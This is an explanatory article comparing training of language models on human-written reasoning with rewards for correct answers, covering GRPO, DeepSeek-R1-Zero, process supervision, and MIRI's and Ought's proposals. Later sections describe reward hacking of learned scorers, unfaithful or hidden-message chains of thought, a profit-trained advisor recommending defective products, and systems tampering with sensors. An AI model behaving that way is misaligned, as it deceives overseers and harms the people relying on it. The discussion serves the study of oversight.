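# Training language models to reason: human-written steps versus rewards for correct answers

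## How the two training methods work

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Once a model can predict text, its developers usually train it further to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science more reliably. They mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which were originally written by people. In outcome-reward training, the model generates its own solutions and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely, regardless of the steps that led to them.

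Researchers expect training on human solutions to keep a model's reasoning human-like and so easier to predict. They expect rewards for correct answers to take its ability further, because nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. Both expectations are disputed, and many developers now use the methods together. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found a rapid shift towards training that combines them.

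### Tokens, base models and chains of thought

A token is a short unit of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number, or a punctuation mark. Given all the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token, typically on trillions of tokens. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this training gives every token equal weight, regardless of its quality. A base model therefore continues text in the manner of its sources and does not reliably answer questions.

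A *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes as intermediate steps before its final answer, and a *reasoning trace* is one recorded chain of thought for one problem. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) measured how much training on these steps helps, using GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 human-written school-level problems and solutions, with two to eight steps per solution. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when trained on full solutions and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

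One of their problems illustrates both methods. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week. If 16 people share them equally, how many does each person get? In the human-written solution, 4 times 2 gives 8 dozen, 8 times 12 gives 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 gives 6 cookies per person.

### Copying a written solution

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the problem as given and the written solution as the target. Write $x$ for the problem and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the solution. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

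$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. Each term contains the probability that the model assigns to the token the human wrote next, given the problem and the human's text up to that point. The loss is zero only if the model gives probability 1 to every token of the solution.

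So every token is a target, including those with no mathematics in them. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Beth", the first word of the cookie solution, and 0.97 to "96" after "12 × 8 =". The name then adds 1.20 to the sum (the negative logarithm of 0.30), about forty times as much as the 0.03 added by the product.

Another correct solution is one step shorter: four batches of 24 cookies make 96, and 96 shared among 16 is 6. SFT gives this solution no credit and may even make it less likely. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "Beth" as the first word lowers the combined probability of all other first words, including "Four". Skill can still carry over from one wording to another, because the same parameters produce both, but the loss does not measure whether it has.

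*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) put this in the language of rewards. Imagine that the model samples its own solutions and earns a reward of 1 for reproducing the human text $y^*$ token for token, and 0 for anything else. Imagine also that each success carries a weight of one divided by the model's probability of writing it. Averaging over samples multiplies every possible text by its probability, the weight cancels that probability, and only the human text survives:

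$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the SFT update, leaving aside the division by length. A 60-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.8 would turn up about once in 650,000 samples, so its weight would be about 650,000. *On the Generalization of SFT* attributes the difficulty that SFT-trained models have with unfamiliar problems to this weight, which is larger the less likely the model was to write the human solution. The algebra is correct, but this explanation needs separate evidence, because ordinary SFT never does the imagined sampling and never computes the weight.

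Repeated training on human-written solutions seems to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model on the same problems 100 times. Its accuracy on a single guess improved almost throughout, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right (now called pass@k, here with k = 100) peaked within the first few rounds and then fell. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, saying the model had come to concentrate on too few ways of solving each problem.

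Human solutions can also contain mistakes. In another sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, guests at a party have 36 sodas and drink 9, 8 and 5 of them, which leaves 14. The human solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11. SFT on that solution trains the model to add the extra 3. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors that invalidate them. Such errors also affect training with rewards, because a checker with 11 as its correct answer would mark 14 wrong.

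### Rewarding the final answer

Outcome-reward training needs only the cookie problem and its answer, 6, without a written solution. The model samples several attempts, and a checker gives each one an *outcome reward* of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For programming tasks, the checker runs tests instead. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that scored well relative to the others. Papers often call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The attempts are *on-policy data* because they come from the model being trained. The model therefore learns from text it already had some chance of writing, including its mistakes.

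A widely used rule for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and the result $A_i$ is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

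*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on outcome rewards without prior SFT, using groups of 16 attempts. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at the cookie problem reach the correct answer, 6. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The pushes balance because the 16 values sum to zero before rounding.

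The same arithmetic gives very different pushes as the number of correct attempts changes:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

A correct attempt gets a strong push when it is the only one in its group, but the update depends on the whole group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by a direction that points from the average wrong attempt towards the average correct one. The standard deviation is largest when the attempts split evenly between correct and wrong.

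When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the model isn't updated. It learns nothing, even from any attempts that came within one mistake of the answer. It also learns nothing when all 16 succeed, though that matters less. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that all 16 attempts fail is 44%; at a success rate of 1%, it is 85%. Bay and Yearick applied the calculation to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, and found that at the common group size of eight, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in 44% of groups. Some later systems, including the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral, discard such groups, according to Wang and colleagues, but this doesn't help the model with problems it never solves. SFT can still train the model on those problems, because a human solution supplies a target for every token even when the problem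 is far beyond the model.

GRPO in this form also gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. One of the four successful attempts might add the four batches to the two dozen and answer 6. Its reasoning would be wrong, but because the answer is right, each token would get +1.73, just as in a careful solution. Another attempt might reach 96 correctly and then get the last division wrong, and all its tokens would get −0.58, including those in the correct steps. Over many problems, the effects of such accidents tend to average out, since adding the first two numbers in a question seldom gives the right answer, but training would still reinforce bad reasoning that often does.

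Outcome-reward training can also take wording into account. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for placing the reasoning in a marked section of the output, weighted equally with the reward for accuracy. GRPO as first published also includes a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference model. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero the penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.001), and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift only from a recent version. OLMo 3 and Magistral drop the penalty. Without such additions, the method does not favour one correct route to an answer over another.

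### Who wrote the trace and how the model learns from it

Who wrote a reasoning trace and how a model learns from it are separate variables in practice, but the debate over these methods often treats them as one. Jiang and colleagues summarize the usual account, in which SFT trains on examples that experts annotated, while reinforcement learning updates a model from its own output. This account ties each method to one kind of author. A trace may also have mixed authorship, when people edit what a model wrote.

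| Author of the trace | Learning by imitation | Learning by reward |
|---|---|---|
| A person | SFT on worked solutions such as those in GSM8K | An expert's opening steps start an attempt; the model continues and earns the reward |
| A model | SFT on a stronger model's traces, or on the model's own correct attempts | GRPO on the model's own attempts |
| A model, with edits by people | SFT on model traces that people rewrote | Possible in principle, with edited steps as the start of an attempt |

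Several of these combinations are in use. DeepSeek-AI trained small models to reason using traces from its larger model. This is called distillation, and the small models imitate steps written by a machine rather than a person. Jiang and colleagues describe hybrid methods in which the model is given the first part of an expert's solution and continues from there.

Imitation and reward can overlap. A developer can sample attempts from a model, discard those with wrong answers, and run SFT on the rest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that this pushes the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement-learning rule, with a reward of 1 or 0. Failed attempts have reward 0 and add nothing to the REINFORCE update, so it equals the SFT update on the successes, scaled by the share of attempts that succeeded. GRPO also pushes the model away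 from failures, because subtracting the mean reward gives them a negative score.

*DeepSeekMath* separates the variables more generally by describing each method's update in terms of the source of its text and a coefficient that sets how much to raise or lower each token's probability. SFT uses a fixed collection of text with a coefficient of 1 throughout, while GRPO uses fresh attempts with the advantage as the coefficient. In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SFT on correct attempts worked better with samples from the current model than with samples from an earlier version. GRPO did better still, so the source of the text and the learning rule both made a difference. Models wrote all the traces, so the comparison does not show what human authorship adds.

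The hope that training on human solutions keeps reasoning human-like depends on who wrote the solutions, while the hope that rewards lead to higher ability depends mainly on the learning rule. An experiment that compares SFT on human solutions with GRPO on a model's own attempts changes both the author and the learning rule, so either could explain any difference in the results.

Even a model that has never had SFT starts with habits learned from its pretraining text, much of which people wrote, so its reasoning is never purely machine-authored. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the text used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model already included chains of thought.

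### Grading steps instead of writing them

*Process supervision* gives a third kind of signal. The model writes the solution, as in outcome-reward training, and people then judge each step of it. They supply a standard without supplying the words. (A second model can take over the judging, usually after training on people's judgements.)

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, if there was one. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled every step before the mark "correct" and every step from the mark onwards "incorrect". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a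 third label, "neutral", for a step that may be technically correct but cause trouble in the overall reasoning.

This changes which attempts at the cookie problem get credit. The attempt that added four and two fails at its first step, despite its right answer. The attempt that made a mistake in the final division keeps credit for the two correct steps before it. The solution with four batches of 24 gets full credit, although no annotator would have written it that way.

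To train on such labels, developers usually fit a *process reward model*, which predicts the label of each step, and use its scores as rewards. *DeepSeekMath* did this within GRPO. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps, so the scores of earlier steps do not affect it.

The main expense is having people judge each step, which is easier than writing one but still difficult. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions in its dataset, PRM800K. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the reference labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

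Uesato and colleagues use "process-based" more broadly to include SFT on human solutions, because both this and grading steps require people who understand the steps. The narrower usage is better for discussing authorship, since a person who grades a step lets the model choose the wording and route, while a person who writes a step chooses them. Experiments have since tested whether grading steps makes a model's reasoning sounder than rewarding its answers does.

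### Three senses of "predictable"

People who favour training on human-written solutions often say it keeps a model predictable. "Predictable" can refer to at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow and check a chain of thought. Human-like wording makes a chain of thought easier to follow but does less to make it easier to check. A person wrote the party solution with the stray 3 in plain sentences, yet a reader can't tell where the 3 came from. A terse trace in bare arithmetic, unlike anything a teacher would write, may be much easier to check. Legibility can still suffer without human examples. DeepSeek-AI reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

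*Faithfulness* is how far the text reflects what produced the answer. A trace can read perfectly and still be unfaithful. For example, a model that has seen the cookie problem before may produce the 6 from memory, even though it writes out a derivation first. The SFT loss scores the tokens of the explanation and the answer one by one, and neither it nor the outcome reward has a term for whether the answer depends on the explanation. The gap between 20.6% and 5.2% that Cobbe and colleagues measured shows that training on written steps helps a model get answers right. But it compares two separately trained models, so it doesn't show whether the steps in any particular trace led to that trace's answer.

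Uesato and colleagues measured how often the trace contained at least one wrong step among problems with a correct final answer. This share is close to a measure of faithfulness, and people can judge it by reading the traces. A high share is a warning, since an answer that does not follow from the written steps must have come from something else, such as luck. A low share is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because a model can write a flawless derivation without using it to reach the answer.

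The remaining sense is whether an observer can foresee what the model will do in new cases. The wording of past traces bears on this only indirectly. SFT trains the model to continue a person's half-finished solution. In use, the model has to continue its own, which may contain an error that no human solution in the training set contained. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as distribution shift with compounding errors, a known weakness of learning by imitation. The model may keep writing in the same style on cases its training didn't cover, so an observer can't detect the change from the style. Outcome-reward training exposes the model to its own mistakes, which should help it recover from them, but it specifies only what counts as success on the training problems. An observer who knows the reward can expect the model to aim for right answers on similar problems, but still not know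 how it will try to reach them or what it will do where no checker exists.

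## The case for rewarding only the answer

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper makes four objections to human-written traces. They cost too much to collect at scale, they carry their writers' cognitive biases, and they often leave out reflection and checking. A model that learns to reproduce them is also "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars", which keeps it from finding better ways to reason that no person would use.

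In the cookie problem, the human solution goes straight from 8 dozen to 96 to 6. If its writer first got 86 for 8 times 12 and then corrected it, the solution doesn't show that. A model trained on such solutions gets few examples of people catching errors, yet it has to catch its own. This is a fault in how people write up their work, though, and they could include more of the process. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, started from much the same diagnosis but tried to improve the written solutions rather than reward only the answer. They built a dataset of "worked solutions" that spell out the whole problem-solving process, and reported that it substantially improved planning in existing models.

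More money would buy more human-written traces, but the limit set by human ability is harder to remove, because people can't write out solutions to problems they can't solve. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if a computer took weeks to find the two. DeepSeek-AI therefore expects machines trained by trial and error to surpass people at any task with an effective checker, however hard people find it.

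### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-AI skipped SFT in this run because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It used a short template to tell the model to reason first and then answer, without advice on how to reason.

DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to compute both the accuracy reward and the format reward. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training.

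Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million. Annotators could not practically write that many solutions. GSM8K has about 8,500 human-written ones. An attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the limit.

DeepSeek-AI tracked the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The average for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the human average. The model also did better than about 80% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces.

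DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative approaches. In one example, an intermediate version was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged the result into a fourth-degree equation, then broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and started again. DeepSeek-AI found that the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training.

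Rewarding only the answer can encourage a model to recheck its work, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on rechecking. Suppose that in one attempt at the cookie problem, the model gets 86, recalculates, gets 96 and answers 6. Because the answer is right, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the correction. If attempts that include rechecking succeed more often than attempts that don't, training makes rechecking more common. It also favours longer attempts wherever the extra work leads to more correct answers.

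Response length and accuracy both jumped when DeepSeek-AI's engineers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, so the company's claim that the growth in length came "solely" from the model's own adaptation is too strong. The prompt template also required the model to do some reasoning before every answer. Still, after pretraining, nobody showed the model when to doubt a step or what to do next.

DeepSeek-AI also says the work demonstrates that SFT may impede the development of good reasoning strategies. The run shows that a strong base model can reach this level without SFT. DeepSeek-AI would need a second run, starting from the same base model and adding human traces, to show that the traces would have lowered the model's performance.

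### What OpenAI reported about o1

OpenAI had described a similar approach a few months earlier in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its reasoning model o1. OpenAI said reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. Accuracy on AIME rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for this training.

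At an OpenAI forum event in October 2024, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo said that thought processes are hard to find in existing text because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere", a point close to DeepSeek-AI's complaint about missing steps. OpenAI therefore had the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Asked about a first "aha moment", one of the researchers replied that progress had been very gradual, with no single day when the method began to work.

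Some accounts of o1 go further and claim that a model learns better from its own chains of thought than from human ones. The video commentary *o1*, from the week of the release, makes this claim when introducing a clip from OpenAI, and adds that training on thousands of human examples works but doesn't scale well. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures comparing the two. Without knowing how OpenAI trained on the human chains, outsiders can't tell whether they were less effective because humans wrote them or because the model was trained to imitate them.

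Nor is it certain that o1 did without human traces. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, guessed that OpenAI had paid skilled annotators to write reasoning paths as starting data, probably with several paths for some problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is better evidence on this point, because DeepSeek-AI published its recipe and the scores are similar:

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority vote |
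|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 attempts) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |

### Human knowledge as a limit

The general argument is older than reasoning models. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge look like one of the few ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

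Applied to reasoning, the argument is that a skilled person's time stays expensive while sampling another attempt keeps getting cheaper. *o1 a technical primer* interprets o1 as another case of cheap computation replacing costly human input. The argument applies to human input that researchers can't easily multiply, such as annotated traces. It doesn't count against human text in general, because pretraining is also a general method that improves with computing power, and it uses trillions of tokens of human writing.

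David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the board game Go, and Richard Sutton argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system, and that this data can't contain new theorems or scientific discoveries. They argue that to go further, a system needs data that improves as it does, which it can produce by acting and observing the results.

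They also doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning. They write that more efficient forms surely exist, which might use symbols or continuous quantities instead of words, and that a system that learns from experience could discover them. They give no example of a language model doing so, and accept that moving away from human modes of thought may make future systems harder to interpret.

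Their thought experiment illustrates the bias that DeepSeek-AI mentions briefly. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on those from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on those from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making predictions and testing them against the world. An agent that only imitates has no such test, so it keeps the mistakes of the period its training data came from.

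This argument applies to more than human-written traces. Silver and Sutton object to any reward based on a person's judgement of an action before its consequences are known, because the agent can't discover strategies that the judge underrates. Their objection covers process supervision by human graders and also some outcome rewards, since they warn against training a model to match expert answers as well as expert thoughts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned its mathematics rewards by matching reference answers. This hardly matters for the cookie problem, because the answer is 6 whatever experts of the time believe. But a science answer key from 1725 would reward a model for repeating the mistakes of that period's physics. Tests that run a program, or experiments that measure a result, come closer to the rewards Silver and Sutton have in mind.

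### How far the comparison with Go holds

Supporters of this view most often cite Go as a precedent. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes DeepMind's successor program, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random moves. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee.

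The two programs differed in design as well as in training, so the researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence that imitating experts can leave a system weaker than rewards would. It is little evidence about training on human examples and then with rewards, because the imitating network was never trained with rewards.

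A match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master addresses that question more directly. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on hand-designed board features, so the human games may not explain the whole gap.

A Go program can start learning from random play, because two players making random moves will still finish a game and one of them will win. But a language model that writes random tokens will practically never solve an AIME problem, so outcome-reward training would have nothing to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn because its base model could already solve some problems. At a success rate of 15.6%, the chance of at least one correct attempt in 16 is 93%.

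That initial ability came largely from the human writing in the base model's pretraining data. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, reasoning traces in that data let the base model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could identify and improve. Some of the web pages in the data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So despite its name, DeepSeek-R1-Zero is more like the original AlphaGo, which began from human games, than like AlphaGo Zero.

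Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. As a Go program improves, so does its opponent, so it keeps winning about half its games. GRPO's updates are largest when attempts are split evenly between success and failure. A language model has no opponent and works through a fixed set of questions, so its developers have to keep finding questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. DeepSeek-AI says the key to unlocking a base model's ability is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

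AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematical proofs, is a closer precedent than either Go program. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both AlphaProof and the AlphaGo that beat Lee started from human examples and surpassed them. These cases support using rewards to get past human examples, but they also weaken the claim that such examples limit a model, unless the model is trained only by imitation.

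### Tasks without a checker

The rules of Go determine who has won, and winning is the only aim, but many uses of reasoning have no rule that determines success. In an essay, Aidan McLaughlin asks how anyone would train a system to write philosophy. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but then the system would never surpass the teacher. McLaughlin concludes that reinforcement learning suits board games and protein folding but not open-ended thought without clear feedback. The point about the teacher is Silver and Sutton's own argument about human judges, but McLaughlin uses it to challenge the hope that rewards will work everywhere.

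DeepSeek-AI largely concedes the point. *DeepSeek-R1* says that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that extending pure reinforcement learning to them remains an open challenge. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek-AI used human-annotated examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning. Even within mathematics, it left out proofs because it couldn't easily tell whether they were correct. AlphaProof avoided that difficulty by writing proofs in a formal language that a program can check. A checker may also be too slow. Long evaluation times kept DeepSeek-AI from using reinforcement learning widely on software engineering.

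Results have also been weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares chat replies with those of a reference model, while the final DeepSeek-R1, which had further training on general tasks, scored 87.6%. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. The lack of a checker may not be the only reason. One of o1's developers said at the OpenAI forum event that reasoning doesn't help with some tasks, such as personal writing and text editing, or even hurts a little.

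Supporters of outcome rewards have suggested ways to apply them to more kinds of tasks. At the same event, a researcher proposed making subjective goals measurable, for instance by defining a good poem as one that moves many people or wins an award. Silver and Sutton would base rewards on measurements from the world, such as heart rate and sleep for a fitness adviser or exam results for a language tutor. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and feedback on the user's satisfaction would be used to correct it over time.

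Such signals could let a system learn without depending on a single expert's judgement, but they arrive slowly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed millions of marked attempts. A checker can mark a sum in a fraction of a second, but a fitness plan may take months to show results. Silver and Sutton expect the pace of real-world trials to slow AI progress, which they consider a possible safety benefit. Easily measured signals can also miss part of the goal, as an exam score does when it captures only some of what it means to know Spanish.

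Developers can get faster feedback by training a second model to predict which replies people prefer and using its scores as the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) applied this to chat models that write out their thoughts before replying. The researchers used another model to compare an 8-billion-parameter model's thoughts on 1,024 user requests before and after the training. They judged that the traits that became more common were often those of good writers. Thoughts and replies both grew longer during training, even in a version without the initial SFT. The same had happened in DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

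So reasoning can grow longer in training without an exact checker. The quality of the result still depends on the scoring model, and DeepSeek-AI found that too much training against such a model could lead to reward hacking. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, it used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Preference rewards also bring human judgement back into training. People can often recognise a better essay than they could write, so a model trained this way may learn to write better than its judges. But the training doesn't reward it for pursuing an idea that they would mark down.

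## The case for training on human reasoning

Silver and Sutton object to human judgement in training because it keeps a system from finding strategies that the judge would underrate. Others want human judgement because a strategy that no person would have approved may be harmful rather than brilliant, and a reward for results reinforces either kind if it scores high.

Proponents of training on human reasoning want a model to reach its answers by steps that people would take and endorse. A person can then check each step without waiting to see whether the answer turns out to be right. When the model fails, its mistakes should resemble the ones people make. Its trainers also never have to reward a result without understanding how the model got it.

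Suppose a model advises a company on which products to launch. If its developers reward it for profits, it may learn to recommend products with a defect that shows up only after the warranty ends. The profits look good, so training reinforces the advice. A supervisor who judges the model's reasons before the launch would reject the plan if the model wrote it down.

*Process Oversight*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, sets conditions for relying on a model's visible reasoning. The reasoning has to lead to the conclusion rather than justify one the model had already reached. It also has to include every necessary step and contain no hidden messages.

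Even when the reasoning meets these conditions, the model may fail to account for a harm. CeSIA points out that when people have driven species to extinction, they have mostly done it by clearing or polluting land without thinking about the species. If the product's factory would poison a river and the model doesn't account for that, its reasoning contains no bad step to reject. The supervisor would have to foresee the damage independently, which gets harder as plans get more complex.

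### Paying people to write down their thoughts

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, announced the Visible Thoughts Project to test whether language models become easier to understand if they learn to write out human-like thoughts (MIRI, 2021). The project used interactive fiction, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI chose this form because models already wrote good English, and an introspective author could plausibly explain why one passage should follow another.

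In the sample MIRI published, the player is a student at a magical academy who hears a shout and asks a friend, Lior, what it was. Before writing Lior's reply, the author notes that the shout came from a fire mage who has just found a zombie. Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he says he hopes the mage isn't about to set the academy on fire. The player never sees these notes, which are meant to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards.

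The plan was to train a model by imitation to predict the next thought from the story so far, and then the next passage from the story and that thought. MIRI hoped that an untrained reader could use the thoughts to predict where the story was going. It also wanted to be able to change the story in a controlled way by editing a thought, which would have tested faithfulness. For example, if someone edits a thought so that Lior knows about the zombie, but Lior still mentions only the fire, the thoughts probably weren't guiding the story.

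Each full story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed it needed around 100 of them, or 30 million words and 20 years of writing. It offered $20,000 for each of the first 10 and $1 million for the next 100.

By January 2022 one team had produced a partial story of 266 steps that met the required standard. In March 2023 MIRI replaced the $20,000 prizes for new stories with a rate of $10 a step, about half as much. It closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had hoped to obtain a new kind of data set and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that "neither hope played out". The newsletter adds that a data set that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later.

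The project therefore ended without testing its hypothesis. It provides evidence that human-written thoughts are slow and expensive to collect, but little evidence about whether they would have made a model easier to understand. Meanwhile, researchers had found that large models would write out intermediate steps when prompted, so nobody needed a special data set just to make steps visible.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, already had little hope for safety plans that rely on human-readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence on whether current systems could produce such thoughts.

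### Judging reasons instead of results

The research organisation Ought made a broader proposal in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). It contrasted systems whose developers supervise the reasoning steps with systems whose developers optimise everything for the final result. People often trust a process without having seen similar results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it well.

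To build an AI system this way, developers break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and collect human demonstrations or feedback for each. Ought gave the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. The system would clarify the question and search for studies. For each one, it would determine whether the participants resembled the person asking, whether the study was a randomised trial and whether the risk of bias was acceptable. It would discard the studies that failed and summarise the rest. A person can check each of these answers without knowing whether iron will help.

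Many tasks allow either approach, or a mixture:

| Task | Supervising outcomes | Supervising process | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Train one network to go from question to answer | Train separate networks to search, extract and summarise, each on human demonstrations or feedback | Keep the separate parts, but learn whichever searches lead to highly rated answers |
| Advising a business | Train on decisions according to later returns | Imitate actions that look good to a supervisor beforehand | Imitate human actions, but let a predictor of long-term results choose between similar ones |

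Ought wanted to train models on the quality of their reasoning, to avoid waiting for results. It expected this to help most with tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a vaccine over decades. Training on outcomes works best where feedback is quick, so it may make AI good at persuading people in short conversations long before it is good at policy.

The longer-term aim was to prevent reward hacking. Developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a measure that only approximates it. Ought argued that systems optimising for that measure will eventually tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions if that becomes the easiest way to score highly. People may be able to avoid this if they understand each part of a system and have reasons to expect that part to do its job. Ought called this approach "safety by construction".

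Supervising a model's reasoning takes more expert time than scoring its results. CeSIA notes that anyone can score a chip design by its size and power use, but judging each design decision requires an expert in chip layout. A commenter on Ought's post suggested that scarce human supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome. That seems right for a chip, where the main aims are measurable, but it doesn't help much with a forecast that nobody can score for 30 years.

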